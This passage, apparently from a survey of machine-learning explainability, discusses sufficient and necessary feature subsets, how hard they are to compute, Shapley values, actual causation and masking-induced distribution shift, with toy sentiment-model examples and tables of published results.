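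Human annotators had marked the sentences in these reviews that described the aroma. Carter and colleagues gave the LSTM only those sentences and compared its prediction with the one for the full review. They report that the marked sentences "often" did not preserve the LSTM's decision, but they give no percentage. In one review the prediction barely changed from 0.900. In a review of a brown ale, it fell from 0.928 to 0.624, well below the threshold for a positive decision.

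Carter and colleagues conclude that the network often relies on different words from those people find appropriate, and they suggest overfitting as a possible cause in the brown ale review. The result shows that text that convinces a person may not be enough for the model, but the marked sentences may still have contained the words the model relied on. Because baseline sufficiency is not monotone, a sentence can contain a sufficient subset and still be insufficient if its other words lower the score.

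Comparing subsets also revealed differences between models of similar accuracy. A second network was convolutional, meaning that it looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. On test reviews, its aroma predictions had a correlation of 0.741 with the true ratings, against 0.756 for the LSTM. But a subset that was sufficient for one network was typically insufficient for the other. Some groups of subsets came only from the convolutional network, including "delicious" and "very nice", which could praise any aspect of a beer. In a group built around "complex aroma", 70% of the subsets came from the LSTM.

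Some subsets are longer. Bassan, Eliav and Gur applied the algorithm to film reviews classified by BERT. It kept 22.57% of the text on average and took 14.9 seconds per review. Anchors kept only 1.12% but reached a ten-minute limit on about a fifth of the reviews.

On a second task, judging how the meaning of one sentence bears on another, only 49.29% of the algorithm's subsets preserved the label when MASK tokens replaced the rest of the input. The algorithm checks sufficiency as it searches, so its subsets should not fail half the time under the same check. The search and the test probably used different replacements or thresholds. If so, the search's guarantee of sufficiency did not apply to the test.

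### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

A text with *n* words has 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50. Trying them all soon becomes impossible as texts get longer. Under standard assumptions about computation, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that no shortcut works for every network built with ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero.

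Finding a smallest baseline sufficient subset is NP-complete. This means a proposed subset of a given size is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. For robust sufficiency, even the check is hard, because it has to rule out a change of label under every allowed filling. The full task requires a search over subsets and, for each subset, a search for a filling that changes the label. It belongs to Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Probabilistic sufficiency requires a search over subsets and, for each subset, a count of the fillings that preserve the label. That task is hard for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>, which is also believed to be harder than NP.

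Finding a nearly smallest subset is also hard in general. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> of the smallest size for any ε > 0, where *n* is the number of input features. Returning the whole input is already within a factor of *n* if the smallest subset has at least one feature, so it is NP-hard to guarantee a much better result in general. For robust sufficiency, the corresponding factor is *n*<sup>½−ε</sup>, just under the square root of *n*.

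These results describe the worst case over all networks and inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the results do not predict how long a practical method will take. A simple search can find short subsets, as it did for the beer reviews. But when such a search returns eight words, the user usually cannot tell whether three would have been enough.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to chosen features can alter a network's output. The standard way to find a robust subset is to go through the features in some order, let each one vary along with those already freed, and use the verifier to check whether the label can change. If it can't, the feature remains free to vary. Otherwise, it stays in the explanation. This takes only *n* queries for *n* features, but each query is an NP-hard problem.

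The result also depends on the order in which words are tested. In the toy review, starting with "superb" releases that word, because "excellent" is enough to support the label while "cast" and "plot" stay fixed. No other word can then vary, so the explanation is {cast, excellent, plot}. Starting with "cast" instead leads to {superb, excellent}. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

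Testing features separately and then releasing them together is unsafe. "Superb" can vary without changing the label if the other words stay fixed, and so can "excellent", but the score can fall to −4 if both vary. Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the harm a group of features could do together, and release the group if even that much harm would not change the label. The limit may overstate the harm, so the subset is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. They used this method to explain the decisions of a ResNet, a deep image network, on small colour photographs.

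Verifiers often run out of time on large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows that an explanation can cover much of an image if it includes every feature the verifier could not settle. The paper's method puts these unresolved features in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries too. This makes it easier to find a change that alters the label, and the method found such changes in networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units. The rest of the explanation consists of features tied to a known change of label, but these are only proven sufficient together with the unresolved features, so highlighting them alone would lose the guarantee.

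### Networks with exact answers

A neural additive model restricts the network so that each feature makes its own separate contribution:

*f*(*x*) = β<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a small network that receives one feature, and β<sub>0</sub> is a constant. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use this structure to find a subset and prove that it is robust and that no smaller subset is.

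The toy model shows why this works. Replacing "superb" or "excellent" with "dull" can lower the score by 4.5, and replacing "cast" or "plot" can lower it by 1.5. The full score is 5, so releasing "cast" and "plot", the two words with the smallest possible drops, can lower it only to 2. Releasing either remaining word as well could bring it down to −2.5. The sufficient subset is therefore {superb, excellent}, and no smaller subset can work, because releasing any other three words could lower the score at least as much.

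In a real additive model, each feature's contribution is a curve, and finding its lowest point within the allowed range takes some work. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on each feature's greatest possible loss and tightens them, in parallel if needed, only until it can sort the features. It then finds the cut-off in the sorted list by binary search. The number of queries this makes to the full model grows with the logarithm of *n*, while a general method may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries.

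Bassan and colleagues compared it with the standard one-by-one search on three tables of medical and credit data. They ran that search twice, once in the features' listed order and once in an order based on the model's sensitivity to each feature.

| Dataset | Average size: exact, listed order, sensitivity order | Average seconds: exact, listed order, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00, 16.58, 16.27 | 36, 635, 637 |
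| CREDIT | 3.76, 12.42, 3.82 | 133, 474, 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59, 15.60, 9.45 | 318, 146, 250 |

The standard search can therefore return explanations about four times as large as necessary, though with a good order its explanations on CREDIT were nearly as small as possible. The exact method was much faster on two datasets and slower on the third.

Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per query cut the time to under seven seconds and gave even smaller subsets. But the verifier could confirm only 31.37% of those subsets as sufficient on CREDIT and 25.49% on FICO HELOC. The subsets were smaller partly because the sampling missed values that would have changed the label.

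The method is fast because the features in an additive model do not interact. An additive model with one word per feature cannot represent how "not" reverses "bad", so the result does not extend to ordinary language models. Bassan and colleagues also acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to the most advanced networks.

### How much masking queries can reveal

All these costs count computation or calls to a verifier. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many masked runs it takes to gather enough information for an explanation, even with unlimited computing power. They study methods such as LIME that score features, and assume that only *k* of *d* features have a score other than zero. Naming those features means choosing among all possible sets of *k*, which requires log<sub>2</sub> of the number of such sets, in bits. If a run can reveal at most *C* bits,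 the number of runs *T* must satisfy approximately

*T* > (*k* / *C*) log<sub>2</sub>(*d* / *k*)

Well below this limit, every method almost certainly returns the wrong set when the problem is large. In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, an exhaustive search began to succeed close to the limit, while regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP, another scoring method, needed more runs. When an image was split into more regions and the number of runs was kept at 300, the explanations stopped resembling the correct answer as the number of regions approached 300, as expected.

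The theorem is about scores that are sums plus noise, not about sufficient subsets. Most trained networks are deterministic, so in practice much of the "noise" represents the network's departure from a simple sum. Karakaya and Ercetin treat that departure as random, which they say gives a cautious estimate of what a run can reveal, so a real network may need fewer runs than they calculate. They suggest that splitting text into more tokens would have the same effect as splitting an image into more regions, but they leave testing this to future work.

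A similar count applies to sufficient subsets when each run returns only a yes-or-no label. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five words from a 200-word review, so identifying the right five can take at least 32 runs. But if a model accepts only the full review and one five-word fragment, every other fragment gets the same "no", and in the worst case a search that can only run the model may have to try billions of fragments before it finds the right one.

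## How sufficiency differs from necessity

Researchers test whether a subset of the input is sufficient by keeping it and masking everything else. To test whether it is necessary, they mask only the subset. A subset can pass either test and fail the other. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation should pass both.

### Keeping a subset and removing it

A subset *N* is necessary if masking it in the full input changes the decision. If *N̄* is all the other features, and a score above 0 means "positive", then *N* is necessary for a positive decision when

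*f*(*x*) > 0 and *f*(*x*<sub>*N̄*</sub>) ≤ 0

The test for whether *N̄* is baseline sufficient uses the same fragment, *x*<sub>*N̄*</sub>. A subset is therefore necessary exactly when the rest of the input is not sufficient.

In "superb cast excellent plot", "superb" and "excellent" are each sufficient for the positive label but not necessary, because either word supports it without the other. Removing both leaves a score of −1, so the pair is necessary. This review contains redundant evidence, meaning separate parts that each support the decision alone.

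Suppose a second model uses the same word scores but subtracts 4 instead of 1. The full review scores 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, still positive, but with only one of the two praise words it scores 3 − 4 = −1. Each word is therefore necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own.

| Words kept | Either-word model (subtracts 1) | Both-words model (subtracts 4) |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 5 | 2 |
| superb | 2 | −1 |
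| cast, excellent, plot | 2 | −1 |
| superb, excellent | 5 | 2 |
| cast, plot | −1 | −4 |

Calling a set of words "necessary" is easy to misread as saying that every word in it is required. In the either-word model, the pair is necessary because the decision changes when both words are removed, but either word alone is enough to preserve it. Calling a subset sufficient means that its words together are enough for the decision (an "and" claim), while calling it necessary means that the decision requires at least one of its words (an "or" claim).

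Necessity also depends heavily on the rest of the input. If "superb" is the only praise in a review, it is necessary for the either-word model's positive label. Adding "excellent" makes "superb" unnecessary, though still sufficient. Carter and colleagues cite this dependence as a reason to prefer sufficient subsets. They also warn that searching for small removals that flip a decision can produce "adversarial artifacts", which exploit a model's quirks and are hard to interpret.

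### Requiring both at once

A sufficient subset can leave out evidence that a user would want to see. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) illustrates this with a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient subsets covered one or two bleeds but never all of them. The necessary subsets covered at least part of every bleed, because any bleed left visible would have kept the prediction high.

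The paper proposes searching for one small subset that is both sufficient and necessary. Let *f*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) be the model's average output when *S* is kept and random values fill the rest, and let *f*<sub>∅</sub>(*x*) be its average output when random values fill everything. Using the absolute difference as the distance between outputs, the search minimises

α |*f*(*x*) − *f*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*)| + (1 − α) |*f*<sub>*S̄*</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>∅</sub>(*x*)|

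subject to a limit on the size of *S*. The first term is small if *S* preserves the output. The second is small if removing *S* returns the output to its average level, which is a stricter demand than changing the label. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The paper proves that if adding features never spoils either property, some subset has both and is smaller than the given sufficient and necessary subsets put together. A method for code models called wheat and chaff also imposes both conditions.

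The combined requirement cannot distinguish the two toy models. In both, {superb, excellent} is the smallest subset that is sufficient and necessary, although either word is enough for one model and the other needs both. The graded version also fails to distinguish them when applied to the raw scores. The two models' scores differ by exactly 3 on every fragment, so the differences in the formula are the same for both models, whatever the value of α.

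A loan applicant refused on two grounds, each enough alone for refusal, has to fix both. If the lender refused only because the two grounds occurred together, fixing one would be enough. In either case, a subset that is both sufficient and necessary contains both grounds.

The combined requirement also does not guarantee that a subset includes all the important evidence. In "superb dull dull excellent", "superb" is sufficient for the either-word model. Masking it in the full review leaves −1, so it is also necessary. The same is true of "excellent", so an explanation could name either word without mentioning the other.

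Trained networks can behave this way too. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) examined an LSTM that labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. Words were masked by replacing them with the unknown-word token. "Choose" alone was enough for the negative label, and so was "even" alone. But masking either word in the full text turned the label positive, although the other remained.

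How masked features are filled in affects necessity as much as sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* also studies a network that detects smiles, for which the sufficient subset covered only the mouth. When the researchers masked the mouth and had an image generator fill it in to match the rest of the face, the generator kept drawing a smile, probably because the dimples and eyes implied one. The mouth therefore failed the test of necessity. This result depends on what the generator can infer from the rest of the face as well as on what the classifier relies on.

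### Separate subsets for separate evidence

Reporting several sufficient subsets can show whether the evidence is redundant. For the either-word model, the algorithm of Carter and colleagues returns {excellent} and {superb} as separate subsets. For the both-words model, it returns the single subset {superb, excellent}. The grouping shows whether either word is sufficient alone or both are needed. Masking all the returned subsets together changes the decision, so the collection as a whole is also necessary.

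Carter and colleagues require the subsets to be disjoint, meaning they share no features. This keeps the search manageable and the list short, but it can hide alternatives that overlap. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that rates the taste of a beer from sentiment words near a word for taste. For "Tastes good, refreshing", the subsets {tastes, good} and {tastes, refreshing} each give the full score. If the algorithm finds {tastes, good} first, it masks "tastes" and cannot find the other subset. It would also return {tastes, good} if the model ignored "refreshing". In Darwiche and Hirth's admissions example, Greg's two sufficient reasons also overlap, since both include his exam.

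Words that count against the decision can also keep the algorithm from finding other sufficient subsets. On "superb dull dull excellent", the algorithm finds {excellent} and masks it. The remaining words together score −1, so it stops without finding {superb}, which would also be enough alone. The algorithm may therefore return only one subset even when the input contains redundant evidence. If it does return several, each is enough alone, at least under the chosen masking.

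### Graded scores for text

Researchers who study text often replace the two yes-or-no tests with scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the text supporting each label. They also proposed two measures of whether a rationale, the part of a text selected as the reason for a prediction, is faithful. Let *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label *j*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

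sufficiency = *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> − *m*(*x*<sub>*r*</sub>)<sub>*j*</sub>

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> − *m*(*x*<sub>*r̄*</sub>)<sub>*j*</sub>

The names are confusing because a low sufficiency score is good, meaning that the model loses little confidence when given only the rationale. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed.

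The logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) converts the toy scores into probabilities. It maps 5 to 0.993, 2 to 0.881, −1 to 0.269 and −4 to 0.018.

| Model | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word | superb | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both-words | superb | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Either-word | superb, excellent | 0 | 0.72 |
| Both-words | superb, excellent | 0 | 0.86 |

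"Superb" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness in the either-word model, and the reverse in the both-words model. The pair does well on both measures in both models. Someone who chose the rationale with the best scores would therefore choose the pair each time and miss how the models differ. The single word's scores look worse, but they show that difference.

The measures can also disagree about which explanation method is better. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by gradients and by attention weights, which set how much each word counts when a network combines the words. They averaged each measure over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), while attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112).

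DeYoung and colleagues interpret a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that the rationale did not influence the prediction. Redundant evidence can also cause a low score. In the either-word model, "superb" contributes 3 of the 5 points, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.11 because "excellent" keeps the probability high when "superb" is removed.

### Necessity as coverage

Watson and colleagues define both notions as probabilities over a chosen collection of inputs. For a condition *c*, such as "the input contains 'superb'", and an outcome *y*,

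probability of sufficiency = P(*f*(*z*) = *y* | *c* holds for *z*)

probability of necessity = P(*c* holds for *z* | *f*(*z*) = *y*)

Sufficiency, like precision, is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the outcome, and necessity, like recall, is the share of inputs with the outcome that meet the condition.

Suppose we build the collection by making fragments of the toy review, keeping each word with probability 1/2. In the either-word model, every fragment containing "superb" is positive, so its sufficiency is 1. Three quarters of all fragments are positive and half contain "superb", so its necessity is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. "Excellent" has the same values, and every positive fragment contains at least one of the two words, so their combined necessity is 1. In the both-words model, "superb" has a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1, while the two words together have a sufficiency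 and necessity of 1.

Watson and colleagues' algorithm lists all the minimal conditions with high enough sufficiency and reports their combined necessity, which measures how much of the model's behaviour they cover. It would list two single words for one toy model and one pair of words for the other. The listed subsets can overlap, unlike those in a disjoint collection.

This kind of necessity differs from the removal test, whose closest equivalent is the probability of a different outcome when the condition fails. For "superb", that probability is 1/2 in the either-word model and 1 in the both-words model. Watson and colleagues point out that the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal definition of necessity is of this second kind, because it treats a word as necessary to the extent that its absence is sufficient for the opposite outcome.

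Watson and colleagues studied an LSTM that wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" positive. "Read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient together for that label, and each was also necessary, since replacing any one of them with "plate" made the label negative. The researchers used "plate" because the model treated the unknown-word token as positive. Their method has to try every combination of features, so they limited this experiment to texts of ten words or fewer.

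### How each list determines the other

Under the robust definition, the full list of sufficient subsets and the full list of necessary subsets contain the same information. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define a contrastive explanation as a subset-minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Such a set is the robust version of a subset-minimal necessary subset. They prove that the abductive explanations, which are the subset-minimal robust sufficient subsets, are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family, and it is minimal if it loses this property when any member is removed.

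If words can only stay or disappear, the two toy models are mirror images:

| Model | Subset-minimal sufficient | Subset-minimal necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word | {superb}, {excellent} | {superb, excellent} |
| Both-words | {superb, excellent} | {superb}, {excellent} |

To prove the theorem, suppose a sufficient subset shared no feature with a necessary one. Changing the necessary subset would then leave the sufficient one intact, so the label could not change, which contradicts its being necessary. Every sufficient subset must therefore share a feature with every necessary one. Conversely, if a subset shares a feature with every necessary subset, the features outside it contain no necessary subset. No change to those features can alter the label, so the subset is sufficient.

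The lists become longer when "dull" can replace any word. The either-word model then has three subset-minimal sufficient subsets, {superb, excellent}, {superb, cast, plot} and {excellent, cast, plot}. Their minimal hitting sets are {superb, excellent} and the four pairs that combine one praise word with one neutral word. Replacing both words in any of these pairs with "dull" flips the label. For example, replacing "superb" and "cast" lowers the score from 5 to −1.

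The duality can expose a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a text. It predicts "skips" for long texts and "reads" for short ones that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "reads" only if the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new} as the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} also guarantees "reads", whether or not the thread is new. The contrastive explanations are {short} and {new, known author}, and their minimal hitting sets are {short, new} and {short, known author}. The omission does not affect the theorem, but it shows that redundant evidence can be overlooked even in a tiny model.

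The duality fails for baseline sufficiency. In "superb dull dull excellent", {superb} is sufficient and {excellent} is necessary, but the two sets share no word, because the sufficiency test masks both instances of "dull" while the removal test keeps them. The LSTM's behaviour with "choose" and "even" breaks the duality in the same way. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) gives a related result for random fillings, where the counterpart of a sufficient subset is a set of features that, when changed at random, alter the label with a probability above a given threshold.

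Researchers use the duality to find short explanations. A smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations is a smallest sufficient subset, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing it this way is often more efficient than searching for the subset directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also concludes from the duality that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal necessary one. The choice between sufficiency and necessity therefore matters most when an explanation shows only one subset.

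### Minimal subsets and Shapley values

Shapley values, the scores that average a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, have a formula that combines many sufficiency tests. If *v*(*S*) is the model's output on the fragment that keeps *S*, feature *i* out of *n* features receives

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

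where the sum covers every subset *S* without *i*. Equivalently, add the features one at a time in a random order and record the average change when *i* arrives. Watson and colleagues show that *v*(*S*) can itself be read as a measure of sufficiency, so a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises it.

Averaging over the orders in which words are added gives the two toy models the same scores. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the model labels the fragment *S* positive and 0 otherwise. Adding "superb" changes the label only if it comes before "excellent" in the either-word model, and only if it comes after "excellent" in the both-words model. Each happens in half of all orders, so both words score 0.5 in both models.

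Camburu and colleagues object to treating Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets as rival estimates of a single correct answer. They imagine a film review model in which "very good" takes priority over "nice", and "nice" over "good". The model rates "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" at 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}, but the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" therefore has about three times the Shapley value of "very", even though "very" is in the subset and "nice" is not. Both answers are correct, because the subset identifies which words are enough for this exact score, while the Shapley values also reflect what the model would do if some of the words were missing.

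Both kinds of explanation can miss evidence that cancels out. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds up the sentiment towards each aspect of a beer. A review that calls the appearance "amazing" (1), the smell "good" (0.6) and the taste "bad" (−0.6) scores 1. The minimal subset is {amazing, appearance}, which omits the smell and taste. The Shapley values include all three aspects but do not clearly show that the smell and taste cancel exactly.

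Masking can also create evidence that was not there. The taste model links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If "smell" and the first "amazing" are masked, the model links the second one to "tastes", so {tastes, second "amazing"} is sufficient. The removal test helps distinguish this artefact of masking from redundant evidence. If only the first "amazing" is masked, the model still links the second one to "smell", so the taste score is lost. In "Tastes good, refreshing", where the evidence is redundant, masking "good" leaves the score unchanged.

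Camburu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of explanation may work better together. Their objection undermines benchmarks that score both kinds against a single answer, but it does not make sufficient subsets unfaithful.

### Actual causes

Philosophers and lawyers faced the problem of redundant evidence long before neural networks. Under the standard legal test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred "but for" that event. This is a removal test, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to explain why it fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it caused the bottle to break.

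Halpern's definition works on a causal model, a set of equations that describe how some variables determine others. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the events would prevent the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of those events meets the first two conditions.

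In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause.

The early-stopping program, which labels the toy review positive without reading "superb", has the same structure. If "excellent" were removed, the program would read on and find "superb", so the label would not change. But if we hold fixed that the program never reads "superb", removing "excellent" leaves a total of −1 and changes the label. "Excellent" is therefore a cause by itself, and "superb" is not. For the adding model, which reads both words, only the pair is a cause. Halpern's definition can thus distinguish between what the two programs used, but applying it requires knowing their internal steps, which masking alone does not reveal.

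Definitions of causation disagree when two events are each enough to produce an outcome and neither prevents the other from acting. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would start the fire. Under Halpern's modified definition, the cause is the pair, and each event is only part of it. If the fire needs both, each event is a cause by itself. These results match the minimal necessary subsets listed for the toy models. *What caused what?* (2017) argues that the modified definition reverses the logical structure of the two cases. Under the paper's own account, the cause is a single event when either is enough and the pair when both are needed. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Pearl, says that one match can reasonably explain the fire if either of two matches would have started it, but not if both were needed. On this point, a sufficient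 subset is closer to what people expect from an explanation.

Another, older way to combine the two notions is to define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, a view that Beckers (2021) takes up in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*. "Superb" qualifies in both toy models, as an element of {superb} in one and of {superb, excellent} in the other. Every feature in a subset returned by Carter and colleagues' algorithm also qualifies, because dropping it makes the subset insufficient. Each feature in a minimal sufficient subset is therefore necessary to that subset's sufficiency, even if removing the whole subset from the full input does not change the decision.

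Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, also require less than full necessity. Their sufficient cause is a minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome in every situation and includes at least one part of an actual cause, something on which the decision could have depended. They prove that the first requirement ensures the second if the features do not influence one another, can take any combination of values and include everything that directly affects the outcome, and if some combination would prevent that outcome.

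The result fails when features depend on one another. In a counterexample from Chockler and Halpern, *A* copies *B*, and the outcome occurs if either is 1. Fixing *A* at 1 guarantees the outcome, but changing *A* alone does not prevent it, because *B* is still 1. Changing *B* also changes *A*, so the outcome does not occur. *B* is therefore the only cause, even though *A* is sufficient.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies Halpern's definition to networks whose inputs depend on one another. In the paper's example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Lowering the expenses reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Correcting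 the cashflow alone does not change the label, because in the causal model the exposure then becomes unsecured. Correcting the cashflow while holding the exposure at its actual value does change the label, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

The only minimal sufficient set in this example is {negative cashflow, high expenses}. Strobel and colleagues argue that the two separate causes are more informative, because the set does not show that changing either feature alone is enough to flip the decision. This criticism is fair when a single sufficient set is shown without context. But if the user knows that no other minimal sufficient set exists, the duality implies that each of the two features is necessary on its own.

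Their algorithm returns every minimal cause. They tested it on networks trained to imitate other, randomly generated networks, with inputs linked by random causal models. Of 115 completed runs, 68.7% had several minimal causes, 13.0% had one and 18.3% had none. Reporting a single cause can therefore omit a lot, though these figures do not show how common redundancy is in real decisions. Every run with up to 28 features finished within the 180-second limit. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that finds all actual causes and tests it on general causal models with up to 15 variables.

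Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags American households on food assistance to be checked for benefit errors. The median number of causes per flagged household was 23. When they ignored the dependencies between features, the median rose to 50, and they classed 14.9% of the reported causes as spurious. Even 23 causes are too many for most readers to take in. The method also needs binary features and a correct causal model of the inputs. These requirements may be realistic for a benefits form based on written rules, but they are hard to meet for the words of a review.

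## Whether a prediction on a fragment tells us about the whole input

Tests of sufficiency and necessity both run a model on an input with holes in it and then draw a conclusion about its decision on the intact input. Many researchers object to that step. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fragments differ from the inputs the model saw in training.
2. Training does not settle what a model outputs on inputs unlike those it has seen.
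3. The output on a fragment therefore need not reveal what the model relied on in the full input.

Such a difference between training inputs and later ones is a distribution shift, and it can mislead in either direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong's *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows a brain scan that an image network correctly labels "tumour". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the network's answers towards "healthy" in general. For such a network, a sufficient subset for "tumour" may have to include irrelevant tissue to offset the effect of the masking, while almost any fragment of a healthy scan would count as sufficient for "healthy".

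### Whether fragments are unfamiliar

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared how two kinds of network classify photographs with parts removed. A ResNet requires a complete rectangle of pixels, so they painted the removed squares black. A vision transformer processes each patch of the picture as a separate token, so they could leave patches out. Given parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. The transformer either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

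The same thing happened across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a quarter of each image blacked out, most of the ResNet's new predictions were unrelated to the picture, while the transformer's stayed related to it.

This effect can make an explanation little better than a random one. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different mask colours, and its top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. When they removed the top-ranked regions, the ResNet's label changed about as quickly with a random ranking as with its own LIME ranking. For the transformer, its own LIME ranking clearly changed the label fastest.

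Whether a fragment is unfamiliar therefore depends on the model and the masking method. Some text fragments are also ordinary inputs, since somebody might write "Superb" as a whole review.

Sound has no obvious blank value to use for masking. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that recognise 527 kinds of sound. They masked 1,100 recordings completely, replacing the sound with zeros, the average loudness at each frequency, or random noise. One network classified the zeros as silence, most of the averages as mains hum, and most of the noise as white noise.

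They also masked only parts of the recordings. In the space of the 527 output scores, they drew a line from the output for the fully masked recording to the output for the original. Between 41% and 77% of the movement caused by partial masking was at right angles to this line, where a method that tracks a single score cannot detect it. Some of that movement would occur even with perfect masking, because hiding a bark but not a voice affects the scores for "dog" and "speech" differently. But its main direction often depended on the combination of network and filling, which suggests that the filling caused part of it.

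### How much training leaves open

Hase and colleagues give a simple case in which training on a task doesn't teach the model what to output for an altered input. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgement by replacing the word with the MASK token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for MASK, which never occurred in that training. That output must come from other sources, such as the model's starting weights and the training settings.

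If the toy review model's training reviews contain no masked words, training doesn't determine the score that a mask receives. A mask could score 0, −1 or 0.5, and any given real review would get the same score from all three versions of the model. But the versions differ in which words are sufficient. As before, "superb" alone is sufficient if a mask scores 0 but not if it scores −1. If a mask scores 0.5, a completely masked four-word review scores 1 and is classified as positive, so no word is needed.

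Trained networks may be less arbitrary than this. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant value, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. If fragments followed this pattern, masking would usually make the network drop the original label. If a fragment still received that label with confidence, the kept features would be the reason, unless the label was already the default guess.

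The ResNet that predicted "crossword puzzle" does not fit this pattern, since it seems to have responded to the grid of black squares. Typical behaviour also doesn't reliably predict what a search will return, because an algorithm that tries thousands of fragments and picks the highest-scoring one will find exceptions if there are any.

### What the output on a fragment does establish

The usual complaint is that when a model's confidence falls, we cannot tell whether the cause was missing information or a strange input. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity does not arise for a single trained model, because replacing certain features changed that model's output. A model for which the same fragment was familiar would be a different model, trained on different data.

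They nevertheless think unfamiliar fragments are a problem, for a different reason. People expect an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. If the output on a fragment depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, the explanation shows something else. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

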